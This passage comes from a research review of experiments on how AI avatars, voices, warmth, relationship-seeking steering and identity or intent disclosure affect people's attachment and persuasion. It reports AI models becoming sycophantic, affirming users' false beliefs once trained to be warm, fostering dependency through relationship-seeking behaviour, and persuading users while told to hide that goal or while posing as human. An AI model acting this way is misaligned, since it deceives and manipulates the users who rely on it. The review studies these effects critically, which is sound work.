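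The product choice was easy to influence because the purchases were hypothetical, the greener product cost no more, and participants chose right after a conversation on the same subject. Some may have picked the greener product to please the avatar, much as Nass's students flattered the computer that had taught them. None of the agents significantly changed participants' support for climate policy, their willingness to share climate information, or the share of a study bonus they pledged to a climate cause. Only the whale raised general pro-environmental attitudes above those of people who had no conversation.

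### What the whale shows about realism

The beluga avatar shifted people's choices about as much as the three women did, so an avatar did not need to look human to have an effect. This matters for the comparison between Maya and the innkeeper because replacing a human portrait with an obviously invented creature may not reduce the avatar's influence at all.

However, the researchers made only the whale's picture less human. It still spoke fluent English in a warm voice and talked in the first person about its home and its pod. They also gave it different things to say from the unnamed woman. An automated classifier found personal testimony in 55% of the whale's passages it checked, compared with 10% of the woman's. The whale might have done worse if it had said what the woman said.

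The four avatars did not differ significantly from one another, but with about 95 people per group, the results are compatible with the whale producing anywhere from roughly 0.2 fewer to 0.4 more choices than the unnamed woman. That range is wide compared with the effect of the avatars.

### Two months later

Half of the participants (287) came back about two months after the first conversation and did the shopping task again. Only those who had talked to the whale still chose significantly more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn suggest that the whale may have been a memorable cue. One participant reported thinking about refills with every purchase and added, "I didn't think it would stick with me but it did."

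In August 2026, between the two measurements, the researchers invited participants to another session with the same agent, so the follow-up doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months. A software fault spoiled many of the records, so it isn't clear how much that session contributed. The whale group's score rose from 2.86 straight after the first conversation to 3.24 at the follow-up, which suggests that something in between raised it, since the effect of the first conversation alone would more likely have faded.

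It also does not show that the whale was more memorable than the other avatars. The whale group made 0.33 more low-packaging choices than the average of the other three avatar groups, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .056). With about 50 people per group, the follow-up could reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation.

### Separating the face from the voice

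An earlier experiment by an overlapping team found no advantage for a voice or a moving face over text. In *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 92 Americans talk for seven to ten minutes with an AI that played an older version of them, 30 years in the future. The system aged a photograph of each participant and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a life story as the older self. Some participants typed to this older self, some spoke to it and heard a clone of their own voice, and some also saw the portrait's lips move. A control group talked to a neutral voice with a neutral face.

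All three versions made people feel more connected to their future self than the control did. The cloned voice raised questionnaire scores by 0.76 points, the moving avatar by 0.74 and the text version by 0.60, but the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the quality of the interaction matters more than its form, but their experiment, with only 23 people in each group, is too small to support this. The unnamed woman's advantage over the text chatbot in the shopping study was about 0.4 standard deviations, and an experiment with groups this small would miss a difference of that size about 70% of the time. The text and voice groups also saw the aged portrait, so everyone who talked to an older self saw its face. The researchers support their conclusion with correlations between how persuasive or realistic people found the conversation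 and how much they changed, but how much people enjoyed the chat could again explain both.

People seem to like avatars. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026), 24 people tried both a text chatbot and a talking avatar for clinical training. They rated the avatar as more useful and said it improved their skills more, but their ratings of response quality did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in response quality, and people who try both versions can guess which one the researchers expect them to prefer. Liking an avatar may not change what people do. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an immersive study in which a visible body increased social presence but did not reliably lead people to choose healthier snacks.

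To measure the effect of a face, an experimenter needs to keep the voice the same and change only the picture. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes software that allows this with commercial voice assistants. It picks up the sound an assistant plays and uses its loudness to move an avatar's mouth, while the assistant itself runs unchanged. A researcher can then randomly assign people to a moving avatar, a still one or none, while the same AI talks to all of them. Hamada and Gu have built the tool but have not yet tested whether the avatar has any effect.

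Even in this design, a person who sees a face may say different things, and the AI will then give different answers. Something similar may have happened in *Future You*, where people who typed talked mostly about careers, while people who spoke turned more often to the meaning of life. An experiment with this design therefore measures the effect of the face together with any change it causes in the conversation. Hamada and Gu point out that researchers could isolate the face by playing everyone the same recording, but the participants would then no longer be having a conversation.

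### Four weeks of conversation

People have little time to become attached to an AI in a conversation of a few minutes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

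Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With roughly 327 people using each mode, a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. Voice is therefore unlikely to have a large average effect over four weeks, at least at five minutes a day. It could still have a small average effect, or a larger one among people who were especially lonely at the start.

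The first version of the paper reported some benefits of voice, and other researchers still repeat them. Albrecht and colleagues, for example, cite the trial as evidence that voice chatbots at first reduced loneliness. The revised version no longer makes that claim. A companion report from the same project, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), calls the effects of voice "highly nuanced" and says that they depended on people's initial emotional state and on how much they used the chatbot. The role of usage is hard to interpret because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

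Participants in the trial who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Heavy use may have made them lonelier or more dependent, but people who were already lonely may also have talked to the chatbot more. Participants who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it. The trial can't show which came first in either case.

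These are 2025 results, and voice systems have changed since then. GPT-Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time, and it can handle interruptions and the "mm-hm" sounds people make while listening. This makes its timing much closer to that of a phone call with a person. The four-week trial can't show whether people would grow more attached to a voice like that.

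The topic of conversation did affect whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used data from the same 981 people and found that their preferences moved towards the AI and away from humans over the 28 days, but only when the conversations were personal.

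## Relationship-building behaviour over weeks

In the four-week ChatGPT trial, a voice did not make people more dependent on the chatbot on average. Relationship-building, such as Maya's messages about last week's quarrel, might have a larger effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested such behaviour in two trials with a total of 3,534 UK adults, to see how its effects depend on how strongly the AI seeks a relationship (the dose) and how often people talk to it (exposure).

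### How a steering vector works

The researchers needed versions of one model that differed in relationship-seeking and in as little else as possible. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, and changed its behaviour with a steering vector.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Those numbers determine the ones at the next layer and, eventually, which words the model is likely to write. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer while it runs. Kirk and colleagues found theirs as follows:

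1. They had language models write thousands of conversations in which each user message came with two possible replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding.
2. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the others less likely.
3. They trained it in both directions at once, so that subtracting it had the opposite effect.
4. They multiplied the finished vector by a number, which set the dose.

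The trials used five doses. At +1 the researchers added the whole vector, at +0.5 they added half of it, and at 0 they left the model unchanged. At −0.5 they subtracted half of the vector, and at −1 they subtracted all of it. If a user mentioned the brother's second loan, the model at −1 might list some points to consider, while the model at +1 might reply that it had been worrying about the user all day.

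The researchers steered the model instead of using simpler written instructions to be warm or cold, because users can undo such instructions. In simulated conversations, the user asked partway through for a different manner, such as "act more like a tool". Models following written instructions then shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The unsteered model also changed easily on request, so the main analysis compares the two positive steering doses with the two negative ones and leaves out the zero dose.

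The vector still changed several things at once, so the trials can't show which of them mattered. Higher doses brought more humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user.

### Twenty conversations

In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned about 400 of them to each dose. They randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. They also gave half a model that remembered earlier conversations. About 91% stayed to the end. In the second trial, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

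The table shows how the main trial's relationship-seeking groups differed from its relationship-avoiding groups. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | What participants rated | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions; using its information or advice | +2.71 |
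| Self-disclosure | Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |
| Tool or friend | Whether the AI was more like a tool (0) or a friend (100) | +14.48 |
| Future companionship | Likelihood of seeking companionship from AI | +5.83 |
| Helpfulness | How helpful each conversation was | +0.22 (not significant) |

Relationship-seeking therefore increased attachment. The researchers assigned the doses at random, so differences between the people in each group can't easily explain the increase. The effects are moderate. Average ratings of distress, understanding and reliance were between about 42 and 50, so the typical participant with a relationship-seeking model was somewhat sadder but not distraught at the end of the week.

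The comparison model was also made deliberately cold. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model matched a dose of about +0.28. Someone who switches from an ordinary assistant to Maya would therefore probably change less than the table suggests.

Participants did not find the relationship-seeking models more helpful. This resembles the trust game experiment, in which human-like cues made a chatbot seem more human but no more competent.

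Reliance is the closest measure of whether someone would follow Maya's advice about the loan, and it barely changed. The topic had a larger effect, with emotional conversations raising reliance by 8.61 points compared with political ones. But someone who discusses a family problem gets advice they can use that week, while someone who debates policy mostly doesn't, so the question was biased towards the emotional group. The researchers also ran weekly tasks on moral persuasion and charitable giving, which would measure influence more directly, but they reserved those results for a separate paper.

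### Appeal faded and sadness grew

In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19, so the rise accounted for slightly more than half of the change.

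Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to machines while they are new. Consistent with this, much of the extra appeal wore off. But the shift from seeing the AI as a tool towards seeing it as a friend was already present after a week and then stayed about the same.

Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all doses, and somewhat faster at higher doses. Kirk and colleagues compare the pattern to the distinction in addiction research between liking an experience and wanting more of it. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, summarised the result in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*: "people actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less."

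That claim goes further than the data. The researchers scheduled the conversations and paid people to attend, so participants had no chance to seek out more. Their sadness and their stated intention to seek AI companionship in future did rise. But sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were rating the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" knowing that the conversations were over for good, rather than until Monday as in the previous three weeks. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70 points a week.

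The trial had one behavioural measure of attachment. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took unpaid time, but 44% did so. On average, people with relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people with the coldest model also did. In the single-session trial, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high. Some participants were probably being polite, as Nass's students were, but politeness alone would not explain why goodbyes were more common after a month.

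### More was not always better

Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at +0.5 rather than +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley. People may not accept a machine that claims to have had a childhood or to have missed them over the weekend. The result also helps explain why bystanders in Anthis and colleagues' study disliked chatbots that claimed a relationship, while users respond well to chatbots with milder social behaviour.

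A company could draw the uncomfortable conclusion from this curve that people would become most attached to a version of Maya only slightly more relationship-seeking than the typical assistant of 2025. Developers often train models on people's preferences between replies in short interactions, when relationship-seeking is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues argue that such training overestimates how much people will like this behaviour after a month.

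### Memory

In the memory condition, another language model summarised each day's conversation, including the user's circumstances, feelings and preferences, and the researchers added the summaries to the AI's instructions. Participants rated how well the AI remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without.

Even so, memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, or on their wellbeing, and its effects on attachment were mostly null. It moved people's ratings of the AI about 3 points towards "friend", a fifth as much as relationship-seeking did. This may be because a relationship-seeking manner already gives the impression of personal attention. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions still rated it 13.2 points more personalised.

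The result applies to summaries of short, paid conversations over four weeks. A companion that recalls two years of someone's life may affect them differently, and losing it may be worse for them.

### Beliefs about AI consciousness

After four weeks, people who had talked to relationship-seeking models rated AI assistants as seeming more conscious (+11.01 points). They were also more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, has feelings and is self-aware (+4.93 points), although most participants still thought it was not. The questions were about AI assistants in general, so a few hours with one model slightly changed people's views of the whole technology.

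In the single-session trial, the corresponding difference in belief was 0.88 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated conversations. That may be right, but the two trials also differed in timing. People in the main trial answered on the day of their last conversation, while people in the single-session trial answered a month after their only one. A single session might have changed beliefs for a week, and the effect of twenty sessions might also have faded after a month. The same problem affects the comparison of intentions to seek AI companionship, which also didn't change after one session.

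### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so the researchers also looked at how each participant changed. They estimated whether a person's liking for the AI (how likeable and engaging they found it) rose or fell over the month, and whether their separation distress rose or fell. This gave four profiles:

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
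| Liking fell | 23.0% ("dependency") | 18.1% |

Relationship-seeking models raised the odds of the "dependency" profile by a factor of 1.28. If 20% of people with a relationship-avoiding model would show the profile anyway, their odds (the chance of showing it divided by the chance of not showing it) are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.32, or a probability of 0.32 / 1.32, about 24%. The increase is roughly 4 percentage points, so about one person in 23 or 24 has the profile because of the model's behaviour. Kirk and colleagues report one in 23.

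The estimate is uncertain. Its *p*-value of .025 comes from a one-sided test for an increase, and the corresponding 95% interval runs from almost no extra people to about one in 11. The difference between people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model and people who had political ones with a relationship-avoiding model was one extra person in 11. That is about the sum of the separate effects of topic and manner, each of which was one in 23.

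The profile records only the direction of two trends, and the trend in distress is based on four weekly answers, so it is not a diagnosis of dependency. Someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 13 while their liking fell from 80 to 78 could fit it. Clinicians assessing addiction look for signs such as loss of control and continued use despite harm, but this trial could not have detected a loss of control over AI use because it set the time and length of every conversation. The profile might identify people who would go on to develop a problem, but nobody has yet followed them to check.

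### Wellbeing, Replika and word games

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking models lifted people's mood slightly more than the others straight after a conversation, but the benefit shrank over the month. The relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of wellbeing, anxiety and depression (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), or on social health, which covered loneliness and social ties (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude even what is conventionally considered a small average benefit or harm. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

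All of these participants talked to an AI, so the comparison can't show what they would have gained from another activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. The 155 people who completed the study were enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so this null result is much weaker evidence than Kirk and colleagues'.

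The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, though not on day 21. It isn't clear whether chatting increased this wish or word games reduced it. Replika was less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the study, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had continued using Replika, compared with 62% who had continued playing. Researchers had recruited these participants to try a companion app, and people who download one because they want a companion may find it harder to stop using.

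Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on a pattern within the Replika group. People who wanted company at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika (a correlation of 0.40). People who attributed more human qualities to it tended to report a larger effect on their social life (0.52), usually for the better. In a mediation model, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third, attributing human qualities to Replika accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting a social impact.

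The first correlation supports part of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's theory, but loneliness itself did not predict anthropomorphism (0.03). A lonely person who has stopped seeking company may anthropomorphise Maya no more than anyone else does.

The mediation result is weaker evidence than the trial's random assignment suggests, because Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned who used Replika but not how human each user took it to be. As in the text-chat studies, enjoyment could have raised both ratings. The researchers also collected both ratings in the same surveys, so they can't show which came first.

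Players who attributed human qualities to the word games also reported a greater social impact, and the estimated link was as strong as in the Replika group (0.31 compared with 0.30). Seeing a mind in a word game probably doesn't improve someone's friendships. It is more likely that some people give higher ratings to everything or were more enthusiastic about their task. Anthropomorphism also had no significant relationship with scores on the study's separate, 18-item measure of social health.

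A stronger test would randomly vary how human the AI seems and then measure people's social lives. Kirk and colleagues came close to this. Their relationship-seeking models seemed considerably more like a friend and more conscious to participants, but participants' social health did not change.

### Warmth can change the advice

So far, Maya and the innkeeper have given the same advice in different styles, but the advice may not stay the same when a company trains a model to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on factual questions, including medical ones.

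The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief, a behaviour called sycophancy.

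Training a model on anything can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had effects similar to those of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They added a control that the earlier experiment lacked by training models on the same kind of conversations with the original replies unchanged. These models often deteriorated as much as the models trained on the warm rewrites. On a test of common misconceptions, a small Llama model lost 9 points with or without the warm rewriting. On trivia questions, a DeepSeek model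 lost 14 points after training on the original replies and only 5 after training on the warm ones. The researchers conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not warmth.

This is a good reason to doubt that warmth caused all of the errors, particularly in small models, but it does not explain why cold rewriting of the same conversations did so little damage in Ibrahim and colleagues' larger models. For this comparison, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and they used roughly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues. Their sycophancy test could also hardly have revealed an effect of warmth, because the three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 94% to 96% of the time before training.

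Their own second experiment also suggests that uniform warmth can make models less honest. With training data better matched to the tests, warm models kept nearly all of their accuracy on trivia and common misconceptions. But all three scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Models trained to be warm in emotional conversations and direct or firm elsewhere scored higher than the uniformly warm ones in every case. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are rough.

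Other research suggests that warmth and sycophancy often, but not always, occur together. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models agreeable or disagreeable personas. Agreeable personas made some models more sycophantic, while others showed no such effect or the reverse. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers had tried to separate the vectors for the two traits.

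The same overlap complicates Kirk and colleagues' results. When they tested their model without human participants, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a somewhat wider range of doses than they used in the trials. The relationship-seeking models therefore probably agreed with participants more, and some of the participants' attachment may have been a response to that agreement.

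A warmer Maya could influence the user's decision about the loan in two ways. The user might trust the same advice more, or Maya might stop advising against the loan and say that helping family is never a mistake. Yazan and colleagues isolated the first effect by giving their warm and neutral chatbots identical answers. A company that trains a model to be warm does not hold its answers constant in this way, and its users would not see what a less friendly version would have said.

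## Being told that the partner is human, an AI, or an AI with a goal

Maya's profile does not specify whether Maya is a person. The company could claim that Maya is human or state that Maya is an AI without changing Maya's messages. Telling users that they are talking to an AI is called identity disclosure, and European law has generally required it of chatbots since August 2026. The company could also tell users what goal it has given Maya, which is called intent disclosure. In most experiments, identity disclosure has had little effect on persuasion, while intent disclosure has sometimes reduced it sharply.

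### The same chatbot with three disclosures

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared both kinds of disclosure in one experiment. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the UK each rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for two to six rounds, and then rated their support again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, to persuade people with facts and evidence without telling them that this was its goal. The chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt to it.

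| Version | What participants saw | Average rise in support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label | A card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the partner was an AI | 13.1 points |
| AI label and intent disclosure | The same card with the chatbot's goal, method and instructions added, and a banner stating the goal | 6.3 points |

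The intent disclosure was hard to miss. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds, and a highlighted box read "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The disclosure also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted the first part of its instructions, and noted that they told it not to reveal its goal.

Telling participants that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2), or about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with no disclosure. Participants who had just read this disclosure still moved 6.3 points in the direction the chatbot argued for.

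Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test to check whether the AI label's effect was smaller than 3.7 points in either direction (about 0.15 standard deviations), a limit they set before collecting data. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between the policies, they estimated the effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within ±3.7, so any effect of the label was small by that standard. The standard is fairly generous, because 3.7 points is more than a quarter of the chatbot's total influence, but the interval is narrow enough to make it unlikely that the label removed more than about a sixth of that influence.

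The label probably failed because participants could tell without it that the chatbot was an AI. When asked afterwards, 98% to 99% of people in every version said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. Almost 30% of the people without a label even remembered seeing one. The experiment therefore shows that labelling an obvious chatbot doesn't make it less persuasive, but it can't show what would happen if people had believed the chatbot was human.

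Many chatbots are now easy to recognize as AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, everyone advised by a language model identified it correctly, while only 64% of those advised by a human thought they had talked to a person. A short phone call gives people less evidence of whether they are talking to an AI, which may be why disclosure reduced responses from the freight company's drivers.

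### When the label is news

People are much less sure who wrote a short text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The message was labelled as written by an "expert AI model" or a "policy expert", or had no label. Without a label, 39% of participants thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest didn't know. With a label, 92% believed it, so the labels did change beliefs about the author here.

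The labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded people. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Compared with the human label, it reduced persuasion by 1.04 points (−0.80 to 2.89), so the human label could still be up to about 3 points more persuasive. Both labels also described the author as an expert, and a message labeled only "AI" might be less persuasive.

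Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested the label's effect in conversations about beliefs people already held. Each of 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another claim that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like conversational style.

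Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. However, the researchers never stated that the expert was human. In their closing comments, 45% of the people in the expert group clearly described a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the others wrote too little to tell. Those who thought they had talked to a person did not change their beliefs significantly more than those who suspected an AI.

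Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect, which means the data fit a model without any of six possible effects of label and style about 518,000 times better than a model with all six. The evidence against an effect of the label alone is much weaker.

These experiments suggest that persuasion by argument depends little on seeming human. If a company wanted Maya to talk people out of lending to relatives, it would gain more by giving Maya good arguments than by pretending Maya was human. Older research also supports this. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with almost 54,000 participants, which found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, although AI had less effect on what people said they intended to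 do.

### A contrary result on COVID-19

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used much the same method as Boissin and colleagues but got a different result. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines and believed a related conspiracy theory. Some debated the theory with a chatbot labelled as an AI, and others with the same chatbot presented as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

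Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points when participants were told their partner was human and about 7 points when they were told it was an AI. The difference was 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2), or about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants also rated the partner labeled human as more neutral and less threatening to their freedom. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better because they thought people would have less to lose by backing down in front of a machine.

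Part of this gap may come from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those otherwise eligible in that group, but had no reason to make a similar exclusion in the AI group. People who doubt a cover story may also be harder to persuade. If the 87 changed their minds as much as the AI group did, including them would shrink the gap from 5.9 points to about 4. If they didn't change their minds at all, it would shrink to less than 2.

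The human label also came with a backstory and artificial delays, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The chatbot wrote in the same human-like, rather blunt style under both labels, which may have seemed odd from a declared AI.

Even so, this experiment is a good reason not to assume that the null results hold everywhere. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the subject affects them personally, as their own health does, and that people have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. If the first explanation is right, the human label would matter more for Maya's advice, because a brother's debts are more personal than pay for student athletes.

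### Bad arguments and fake pictures

A human label can also make people more forgiving of bad reasoning. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to judge the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy. One comment argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw the same label on every comment.

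On a five-point scale, fallacious comments scored an average of 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, and 2.40 without a label. Sound comments scored about the same under every label. The AI label made little difference compared with no label, so the gap seems to reflect leniency towards humans more than suspicion of AI. The leniency extended to humans with AI assistance (3.37), but not to an AI with human assistance (2.59). Participants who saw the human or AI-assisted human label also finished about three minutes sooner, so they may have read less critically.

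This result is compatible with the null results on persuasion because Nahar and colleagues didn't measure persuasion. Someone can find the snake argument more logical without changing their mind about snakes. The quality of the arguments also differed, since Gallegos and colleagues used factual messages and corrected their errors by hand. If a human label helps mainly when the reasoning is poor, passing Maya off as human would lend the most credibility to Maya's worst advice. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain why the label mattered in the COVID-19 debates, where the chatbot was correcting false beliefs.

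A label more obviously matters when the origin of the content is itself evidence. A photograph of an event is evidence that it happened only if somebody took it there, whereas a statistic about unpaid family loans is equally true or false whether a person or an AI quotes it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with AI-generated images in social media posts, in which labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

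### Opening up to "Sam"

The partner's stated identity may matter more when the user does the talking. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment by Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots in random order. Both followed the same script of questions about health, work, social life and personal goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called "Sam".

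People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more, found the conversation more comforting and thought Sam had more of a mind. Most still suspected that both partners were chatbots. Laban concludes that the introduction alone produced a social response, whether or not people believed it. That would fit Reeves and Nass's account.

The evidence is limited. With 22 people, even an experiment in which everyone tries both versions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The results were also mixed. Participants rated D12 as slightly friendlier and used more emotional language with it, but trust did not differ significantly. Sam was presented as human and also had an ordinary name, so either could have affected the responses. Participants who didn't believe Sam was human could easily have guessed what the experiment was about.

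A larger experiment supports the general idea. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 334 German students answered eight personal questions, on subjects such as their most treasured memory, and read a partner's answer to each. Either people or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. The researchers told some participants that the answers came from a human and others that they came from an AI, regardless of which had actually written them.

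Students who thought the partner was an AI felt less close to it afterwards (3.72 compared with 4.17 on a nine-point scale, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation). They also wrote about 8% less, although the share of personal and emotional words in their answers was the same. But even students who saw the AI label felt about one point closer to their partner after the exchange than before it.

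These findings can all be true because the outcomes depend in different ways on who people think they are talking to. A reader can weigh evidence about a policy without knowing who supplied it, but part of the comfort of confiding in someone comes from believing that another person has understood. People also excuse mistakes in a person that they might not excuse in a machine. A false claim that Maya is human might therefore leave the user's opinion of family loans unchanged but lead them to write more about the brother and feel closer to Maya. Confiding in Maya could make later advice more persuasive, but experiments lasting a few minutes can't show whether it does.

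### Why a stated goal changes the response

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain the effect of their intent disclosure with persuasion knowledge, a person's awareness of when and how someone is trying to persuade them. The concept comes from a 1994 model by the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright. According to the summary in *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic behind it. Suppose the user learns that Maya is run by a bank that sells personal loans, and that the bank has instructed Maya to discourage lending within families. "Don't lend him any more" would then sound less like concern for the user and more like an attempt to win the brother as a customer. Learning only that Maya is an AI would not lead the user to that interpretation.

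The participants' answers fit this account. Disclosing the AI's intent raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale compared with the AI label alone. People reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads (0.49 points) and found it more manipulative (0.62 points). They also felt 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale but not significantly angrier, so the disclosure seems to have made them scrutinize the chatbot more than resent it.

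Participants answered these questions after giving their final opinion on the policy, so the order of events is uncertain. Someone who remained unconvinced might have concluded afterwards that they had been arguing back. Some participants may also have understated how much their opinion changed, since few people like to admit that a machine changed their mind when they had just been warned it would try.

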